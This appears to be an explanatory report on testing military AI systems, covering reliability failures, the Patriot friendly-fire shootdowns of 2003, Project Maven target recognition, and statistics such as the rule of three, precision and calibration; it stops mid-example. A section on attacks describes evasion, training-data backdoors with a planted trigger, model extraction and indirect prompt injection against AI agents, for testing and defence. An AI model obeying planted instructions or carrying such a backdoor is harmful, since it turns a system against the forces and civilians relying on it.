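# Evaluating defence AI systems for reliability failures and adversarial threats

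## The three dangers and how militaries test

Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. Armed forces do this for aircraft, missiles and radios before troops rely on them. They now also test systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that finds vehicles in camera images, language models that summarise reports, and drones that steer themselves in the last part of an attack. Most of these systems use machine learning. To build a model that can tell a tank from a bus, engineers give it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Because engineers don't write the rules for telling the two apart, an inspector cannot learn from the code what the model will do with a new picture and has to test it.

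Most of the published evidence on such trials is American, and it comes largely from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and the agencies and committees that advise it.

### One drone, three dangers

A small drone that recognises vehicles in its camera image and marks the military ones as targets might fly over a road after heavy snowfall and label a bus as an armoured personnel carrier. The error occurs because snow hides the windows and the developers trained the model on summer pictures. This is a reliability failure, meaning harmful or wrong behaviour by one's own system that no enemy caused. The gap between the summer pictures and the winter road is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use.

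Some weeks later the same drone passes over a tank and reports nothing, because the crew has painted a pattern on the hull that makes the model miss it. A human observer would still see a tank with odd paint. This is an attack on one's own AI, a deliberate act to make a friendly system fail, leak information or misbehave.

Even if the drone has no faults, the enemy may fly a better one that finds friendly tanks sooner and from further away. This danger is adversary AI, an AI system that an opponent uses against one's forces or society.

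The tank crew studies the drone to find its weak points, whereas changes in weather, seasons and vehicle models are not aimed at them. If the drone's owners photograph the crew's pattern and retrain the model on it, the crew can try another, so the repair may work only for a while. Different people are also responsible for each danger. A developer can add winter pictures to the training data, and a commander can ground the drone when snow lies to keep it inside its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which testers have tried and approved it. But no one on the friendly side can retrain the enemy's drone.

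| | Reliability failure | Attack on one's own AI | Adversary AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gaps in design, training data or instructions for use | An opponent who exploits the model's weaknesses | An opponent's own engineering |
| Does the cause adapt? | No; conditions change, but without aim | Yes, to each repair | Yes, to each defence |
| Who can fix it? | Developer, programme office, commander | The same people, until the opponent finds another way in | Nobody on the friendly side, which can only improve its defences |
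| Evidence that counts | Representative trials, in known numbers | The best efforts of skilled attackers who know the defences | Trials of friendly forces against captured systems or threat surrogates (stand-ins for enemy systems) |

A drone can also do wrong while working exactly as specified. Suppose the written requirement is to mark every large vehicle on a certain road after dark, because the enemy moves supplies there at night. The drone correctly detects the bus and marks it, so it passes the test. Classified by cause, this is a reliability failure, since no enemy was involved, but more training pictures will not help. The people who wrote the requirement have to change it, and for that they need an assessment of whether the requirement itself is lawful and ethical. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that testers start with the requirement,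 before anyone builds anything. They suggest playing out cases in which a system succeeds technically but fails ethically, and asking everyone with a stake in the system to state what it must never do. For the drone, a rule such as "never mark a vehicle that may carry civilians" would give testers a criterion that the original requirement lacked.

### Four ways to gather evidence

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks specifications while the system is being designed and built. For the drone, this would include running the model on thousands of stored images, finding that it does badly on snow, and training it further. Operational testing measures whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions. It may reveal faults that no image set could, such as operators with three seconds to decide accepting whatever label appears on the screen, a tendency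 psychologists call automation bias.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, says that aircraft traditionally went through developmental and operational testing in phases that did not overlap. An aircraft had to pass developmental testing before it moved on to operational testing, and it went back to the engineers if it failed either. The committee judged that this sequence had worked well for some 70 years but does not work for AI. It considered it certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Developers then have to retrain the model, and testers have to check the new version under both the old and the new conditions, so testing has no natural end. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process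 for any of this. The Department of Defense has since issued guidance for both kinds of test. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing.

Red-teaming is testing in which a team plays the opponent and searches for ways to make a system fail. The name comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which, according to Majumdar and colleagues, used blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, stays close to this original sense and defines a red team as a group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack. The term has become broader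 in civilian AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often but not always by adversarial methods. A "red-team result" may therefore concern accidents or attacks, and a reader has to check which.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a bad response. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate describes a single session, may change if the test is repeated, and is misleading when the attempts don't reflect how the system is actually used. Two systems with the same rate may also have faced attackers of very different skill.

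Red-teaming and operational testing can overlap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* requires operational testing to include cybersecurity testing with representative users and, where applicable, network defenders and cyber threats.

An assurance case uses the test results to support a claim about a system. It consists of the claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. The claim might be that the drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones less than once in a thousand sightings, in daylight and without snow. The evidence would be the trial records. The argument would need to include reasons to believe that those trials resemble the missions the drone will fly, and a sceptic should usually question this part.

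### How an opponent attacks a model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* is its latest edition. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so their scheme doesn't cover the bus in the snow. Four of their classes of attack matter most for military systems.

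In an evasion attack, such as the painted tank, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Laboratory researchers usually treat this as an optimisation problem and compute the smallest change that flips the model's answer. Printed spectacle frames have misled face recognition, and black and white stickers have made a classifier misread road signs. Physical examples like these are harder to make than digital ones because the pattern must still work when distance, angle, light and camera change. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

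Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who can slip material into the training data or tamper with the model may degrade its overall performance, which ordinary accuracy checks tend to catch. A backdoor is harder to find. For example, an attacker adds pictures of tanks that have a small mark and are labelled "truck", and the model learns to associate the mark with trucks. It performs normally until a tank with that mark appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite research which found that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

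In extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model, records the answers, and uses them to work out its structure or build a copy. According to the theoretical results in the taxonomy, a perfect copy is out of reach, but an imitation can be good enough to practise attacks on, so extraction is often a step towards evasion. An opponent who shoots down a drone and recovers its computer may not need extraction.

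Prompt injection works on language models because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so a sentence hidden in a document can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, in which a third party plants it in an email or web page that the model will later read. Indirect injection becomes a military problem once staff officers let a model read documents that an enemy could have written. The danger is greater for an AI agent, a model with tools and memory that carries out a task over many steps, because the planted text can lead to actions.

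The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference in all four classes. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack assumes little more than the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Testers use white-box attacks, though they may look unrealistic, because they approximate the worst opponent.

### What a run of clean trials can show

Suppose testers fly the drone past vehicles n times and it never makes a mistake. They would like to know how high its true failure rate, p, could still be. If each trial is independent and fails with the same probability p, the chance of a single clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is

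(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be just barely plausible, with a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to papers of 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate for large n. The rule is used mainly in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30.

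For the drone, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim of "below 0.1%", and each further tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many. If the drone fails once in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and testers need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

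The derivation assumes independent trials, but 300 frames from one video of one bus are not independent, since whatever makes the drone right about the first frame probably makes it right about the next. The failure rate p is also an average over the conditions that the testers included. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in snow. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% across the whole mix but about 10% for snow, because only 30 trials cover it. A unit that deploys to the Arctic in January should use the 10% figure. Testers can address this by finding out where the drone will fly and running more trials there, though this is expensive. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Still, sampling lets testers quantify their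 uncertainty.

### Why the bound fails against an opponent who searches

An opponent breaks the assumption that inputs arrive by chance. Let D(x) be the share of trials in which the drone meets scene x, and let f(x) be 1 if the drone fails on that scene and 0 if it does not. Testers estimate the failure rate, which is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all scenes. A bound of 0.1% on this sum means that the failing scenes, taken together, seldom turn up by chance, though some may still exist. An opponent can replace D with a distribution that puts all the weight on a scene where f(x) is 1. The drone's failure rate can then come close to 100%, whatever rate the testers measured.

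The painted tank is a more extreme case because no tank in the trials carried the pattern, so D(x) for that scene was zero and its term dropped out of the sum. Two drones that differ only in whether the pattern fools them would produce the same results in 3,000 clean trials, or in 3 million of the same kind, and no statistical method can tell them apart from such data. An attacker who plants a backdoor arranges this on purpose. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, as Vassilev and colleagues note, or the backdoor would be discovered.

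Once an opponent finds an attack that works, they repeat it. A drone with a failure rate of 0.1% would miss an average of one tank in every ten columns of 100 ordinary tanks. If the enemy paints a whole column with a pattern that fools the drone nine times in ten, it misses about 90. Accidental failures are spread over many missions, but the enemy can cause these failures all at once and choose the day.

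A very low failure rate does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long search. An opponent who tried scenes at random would need 1/p attempts on average, where p is the failure rate, or 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Attackers instead use the model's responses to see which changes bring it closer to an error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Such methods can find failures in a model that never erred in ordinary trials. An opponent can also search on a substitute model without querying the real one, since adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

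A more accurate drone is not necessarily safer. Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and report a trade-off between them. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, which usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Making the drone harder to fool with paint may therefore make it slightly worse at recognising buses, so tests of both accuracy and robustness have to follow every change. There is disagreement over whether the same people should run both.

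Testers can still apply the rule of three to one fixed attack. If they paint one pattern on a tank and the drone recognises the tank in 300 independent passes, the rule implies that the pattern works less than 1% of the time under those conditions, but the result doesn't show how well a different pattern would work. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs against it, is a more informative test. Defences have done poorly in such tests. One group circumvented 13 published defences, and an earlier pair of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. When a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill, time and access. Vassilev and colleagues caution that an actor with more time, resources or luck may succeed where the evaluators did not.

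Mathematical guarantees are possible in some cases. Formal verification can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer, but it does not scale well to large models, and a tank crew can paint its vehicle in ways that exceed that size. For language models, a mathematical result shows that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues do not conclude that adversarial testing is pointless, since it can close off many routes of attack and make the remaining ones require more resources than most opponents will commit.

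How well attacks on AI would work on a battlefield is largely unknown. DARPA points out that most have been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, and that the findings may not carry over to military operations. An enemy who paints a tank to fool a camera he has never examined, then drives it through mud, may succeed much less often than the published rates. He may also combine the paint with jamming or a cyber attack and do better.

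## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, and its launchers fire guided missiles at threats. No enemy interfered with the system on either occasion, so both losses were reliability failures.

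Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, without machine learning, and an inspector could have read them. Writers on military AI still use the case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists the second shootdown as *Incident 445*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, includes Patriot among older systems that can select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. A crew with seconds to judge a computer's label has much the same task whether engineers wrote the rules or a training procedure produced them. The case has no bearing on training data or adversarial examples.

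### The Tornado

The main public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in the British record), the Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. The crew queried the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), which prompts an aircraft for a coded reply, but received none. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

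The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, which is enough time to make a radio call. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds, in which a crew can do very little. Neither source explains the difference, and the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

Several separate faults had to coincide. The programmers had based the missile criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen didn't know to follow the procedure for a failed IFF. Coalition aircraft also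 used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed.

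### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a human stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He had named Patriot as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

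Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's later account, however, the track never belonged to the jet. If so, better identification of aircraft might not have saved White. Outsiders cannot settle the point because the Army board's reports are classified. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley attributed to hindsight bias.

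### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged during the 30-day campaign. Patriot also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. This is an error rate of about 0.005% across all sorties, but the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets Patriot engaged.

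Let F be the number of friendly flights, a the chance that Patriot engages any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles it engages. The share of engagements that are wrong is

F × a / (F × a + M).

With F = 41,000, a = 1/20,500 and M = 9, this gives 2/11, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2%. The task force similarly said that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suits heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Testers would also have struggled to discover such an error rate by flying aircraft past a battery, since by the rule of three they would need about 60,000 passes without an error to show that the rate was below 0.005%.

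The task force still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Any change that makes crews slower to fire may save aircraft but also let a missile through, so a test has to count both friendly aircraft shot down and missiles missed.

### Automation bias

Many analysts attribute the accidents to automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction. They put the Patriot accidents in the second group.

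There is good evidence that the Army encouraged such errors. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators criticised training based on "rote drills". Kahn and colleagues add that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argue in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that automation also turned operators into supervisors, who tend to lose track of the situation and let their skills decay. An Army general described the job to Hawley as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

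The diagnosis of automation bias fits the crews' training better than it fits the shootdowns themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check the target with an IFF query and had little else to consult, so a crew without automation bias might also have fired. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not mean to approve a launch, and either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. None of the published accounts measures how often Patriot crews accepted a wrong label that they could have caught.

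### How to test the crew and machine together

Let m be the chance that the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and c the chance that the crew fires on an aircraft once it has the wrong label. The chance of a wrong shot is

m × c.

A software test estimates only m. If m is 1 in 1,000, a crew that stops nine in ten wrong engagements reduces the combined rate to 1 in 10,000, while a crew that stops one in ten reduces it only to 9 in 10,000.

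Testers can estimate c by planting errors. In a simulator, they put a missile label on a friendly aircraft without warning the crew, and record whether the crew fires. They show comparable crews the same tracks without labels. Suppose crews fire on 40% of the mislabelled aircraft and on 10% of the same aircraft unlabelled. The 10% reflects the difficulty of the task, and the other 30 percentage points are the effect of the wrong label, which is automation bias. To catch errors of omission, testers remove the label from a missile and see whether anyone notices. The test should also include correctly labelled missiles, because otherwise a crew that never fires would get a perfect score.

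The third measurement is the time to override, from when a wrong label appears to when the crew blocks the launch. Evaluators have to compare it with the time available. If most crews need 25 seconds, a minute is enough to stop a wrong engagement, but with only 10 seconds even sceptical crews will almost never manage it.

Such tests are easy to spoil. Crews who meet a planted error every few minutes learn to look for one, so the errors have to be rare and the watches long, which is expensive. Even if crews stopped all of 30 planted errors, that would only support the claim that c is below about 10%. The errors must also resemble real ones. The computer and the crew both relied on the Tornado's IFF, so when it failed, both checks failed. A test that plants wrong labels on aircraft with working IFF would greatly underestimate c. The crews also need ordinary training on the system being tested.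 Hawley warned that if their skill is uncertain, nobody can tell whether a result reflects the equipment or the people. He also objected to relying on questionnaires, since operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

### The Aegis comparison

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has similar technical options. Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis and Patriot mode by mode and find that both can identify tracks automatically and, in their most automatic setting, fire unless a human intervenes. The Navy, however, gives more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Two people in a van handled Patriot engagements. The Navy also told crews in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and that they should get aircraft to the contact if they had time.

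This arrangement has also failed. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under great stress during a fight with Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Because more trust in the machine would have helped here, whereas less would have helped in Kuwait, a planted-error test should include correct labels that contradict what the crew expects. Two systems are too few to show which division of work between crew and machine is safer.

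### Did testing fail, or the response to it?

In his 2017 account, Hawley blames the Army's response to warnings about Patriot's automatic mode. His own studies, begun in the late 1970s, had supported the view that this mode was unsuitable against conventional aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use it. After Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic operation despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, but he says it had no effect. Later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident.

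A Defense Science Board task force independently supported part of this, finding that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. Its members wrote that they remained "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

According to Hawley's 2007 review, operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and information about it was not added to operator training or procedures. The developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested this. The Army's human-factors specialists, Hawley's own community, were still assessing controls, displays and questionnaire answers as they had when crews ran the system by hand. When human errors did appear in test results, officials usually dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and most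 were never fixed.

Testers had found that the formula's m was too high, but the Army did not act on the finding. Nobody had measured c. Without that measurement, the high m was easier to accept, because a known software fault looks tolerable as long as everyone believes the crew will catch it. Both the testing and the response to it failed, though the evidence is limited. Much of it comes from one Army psychologist who had warned of the problem and was later proved right, and he quotes few figures from the tests.

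In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the wartime faults. Hawley's team evaluated human performance during the test and found simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, "all-too-frequent". Planners scripted events to work around the crews' weak preparation. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems, and the team came under heavy pressure to support the release. The programme manager had to submit a plan to correct any hardware or software fault that a test revealed, but when a test revealed poor training, the Army's independent evaluator could inform the training commands but could not require them to reply.

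In its assessment for fiscal year 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing operational tests, called for simulators that present Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Since the second accident, the Air Force had kept the authority to approve every Patriot shot, but Hawley considered this safeguard often too slow against ballistic missiles.

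## Testing target-recognition software for reliability

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for using software to find military objects in images. It began in April 2017 with drone video, and by 2020 its developers were also training models on satellite photographs. Maven's models learn from labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules as Patriot does, so testers have to examine the training data as well as the machine and its crew.

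According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, special operators in Somalia found the first version of the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. By the summer of 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was trying Maven for targeting. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

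Two sets of Pentagon guidance cover how to test target-recognition software. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four frameworks (CDAO, 2024), which cover the model alone, its users, its integration into a larger system, and operational testing. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing summarises these frameworks and divides the work into four steps: evaluating the data, evaluating the model, testing the complete system, and tracking it after fielding.

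### Defining the operating envelope

A team testing a model that marks tanks in overhead images first has to define the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. This is fairly simple for an aircraft, because engineers can state a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. The Department of Defense notes that an aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly within those limits, and that physics predicts the exceptions, such as abrupt changes near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where an image model will fail. Its weak spots may be scattered well inside its operating limits instead of near them.

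The team can still list the factors that probably matter, such as terrain, season, light, sensor type, viewing angle, and the type and condition of the vehicles. Maven's record is a reason to make the list long. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. All of these are distribution shifts. An envelope of "people and vehicles in daylight, seen from a drone" would have included both Afghanistan and the Philippines. If it had also named the background, a commander in the Philippines could have seen that nobody had tested the model for that terrain.

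A longer list defines the envelope more precisely but is harder to remember. The CDAO framework on users therefore calls for testing whether operators know the system's limits.

### Keeping test data separate

Developers normally divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to guide choices during development, and the test set only at the end. The test set typically contains 10 to 30% of the data. The Department of Defense describes a further split that gives independent testers a separate set of images. If developers can see a test score, retrain and try again, they gradually fit the model to the test, and the score rises even though the model performs no better in the field.

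With drone video, the team should assign whole flights, or preferably whole locations, to either the training set or the test set, rather than dividing the images at random. Two frames taken a second apart show the same truck on the same road, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well because it has already seen that truck. A test set that closely resembles the training set shows little about how the model handles new conditions, but one with almost nothing in common with it may make the model fail without showing why. Methods for measuring this similarity are still a research topic.

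The labels need checking too. *Point, click, destroy* states that training a single algorithm requires around 10,000 accurately labelled images. In a test set, wrong labels distort the score, so if 5% are wrong, a perfect model scores only 95%. If analysts produced the labels by looking at the same pictures as the model, the test measures agreement with the analysts, including their mistakes. Photographing a decommissioned tank parked in a known place gives a more reliable label.

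Few test ranges have a Chinese missile launcher, though. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians and streetlights. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. The guidebook advises comparing the statistical structure of the synthetic and real images and checking whether the model performs differently on them. A model that scores well on synthetic images may only have learned the quirks of the software that generated them.

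### Choosing the conditions

In December 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program, according to the Defense One article. The program first processed data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then processed data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set, and he blamed the training data.

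The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published account doesn't show which change caused the failure. Testers can separate these causes through design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing combinations of conditions. To study angle and number with one sensor, they would test four combinations: one missile from the side, one from above, several from the side, and several from above. If accuracy collapses for a single missile from above, the angle alone can cause the failure. If it collapses only for several missiles from above, the two conditions interact, and a team that changed one condition at a time would have missed the problem.

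The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two settings each give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If the team only wants every pair of settings to occur together at least once, six well-chosen combinations are enough. Such a set is called a covering array, and it uses few tests to look for faults that two conditions trigger jointly, such as snow with a steep viewing angle.

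A covering array does not measure how often the model errs in each condition. For that, the team needs many independent sightings per condition. If the success rate is p and there are n sightings, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a success rate of 70% (p = 0.7), the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for 300 sightings and 16 points for 30. Thirty sightings in snow would therefore be too few to distinguish confidently between models with success rates of 70% and 60%.

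Design of experiments relies on interpolation, the assumption that performance between two tested conditions is close to the results for those conditions. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning models often break this assumption, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Searching for the worst case is useful even when no enemy is involved. Testers use each result to choose the next test. For example, if the model weakens at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, they try 65 and 70, then add shadow.

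### Counting errors

The team should report results for each condition, since an overall average can hide poor results in snow. It also needs to report each kind of error separately. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. An operator looking at an alarm mostly cares about precision, which depends on how common targets are.

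In a hypothetical example, a model with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate examines 100,000 vehicles, of which one in every 1,000 is a target.

| | Targets | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The model finds 95 of the 100 targets but also flags 1% of the 99,900 other vehicles, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision is 95/1,094, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Overall accuracy is still 99%. A program that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.9%, despite missing every target. The guidebook gives a similar example of a terrorism model that always predicts no attack.

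If b is the base rate (the share of vehicles that are targets), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong for a similar reason, as friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. If the image model were used on a road where one vehicle in ten was a target, its precision would rise to 91% with no change to the software. To reach even 50% precision at the original base rate, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

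Measured precision therefore depends on the mix of images in the test set. If half of them show targets, this model's precision is 99%, and a buyer could easily expect the same in the field. Testers should measure detection and false-alarm rates in each condition, then calculate precision for the base rate they expect on the mission. An unbalanced training set can also cause false alarms. If it contains too many giraffes, a model may report giraffes in pictures without any, which the guidebook calls "giraffing". A model trained almost entirely on pictures of tanks could likewise report tanks that aren't there.

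Published accounts of Maven's performance rarely make these distinctions. Press reports in 2024 said that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps. Those look like detection rates, but without the false-alarm rates nobody can calculate what share of alarms was real. The Somalia result, in which more than half of detections were wrong, measures precision. The invented model above would do worse on that measure even though it finds 95% of targets. The two results cannot show whether Maven improved between them.

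These figures describe past versions of the software, which developers have kept working on. Outsiders have trouble finding newer figures. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Jon Bateman, the host of a 2026 Carnegie Endowment podcast on Maven, complained that the government won't tell the public how the main military AI systems work or whether they are effective. The Brennan Center's policy report *Business of Military AI* describes many claims about the effectiveness of military AI as untested. Secrecy makes it difficult to tell whether a claim is untested or its test results are classified.

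### Checking calibration

Image models usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Simpson considered poor calibration the most worrying part of the Air Force trial, in which the program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

Accuracy, precision and recall do not use the size of the score, so the team has to measure calibration separately. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort n detections into M groups, or bins, by confidence score. For bin m, let n_m be the number of detections, acc_m the share that are correct, and conf_m the average score. Then

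ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where the sum runs over all M bins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 detections.

- 500 have an average score of 0.95, and 80% of them are correct, a gap of 0.15.
- 300 have an average score of 0.75, and 70% are correct, a gap of 0.05.
- 200 have an average score of 0.55, and 50% are correct, a gap of 0.05.

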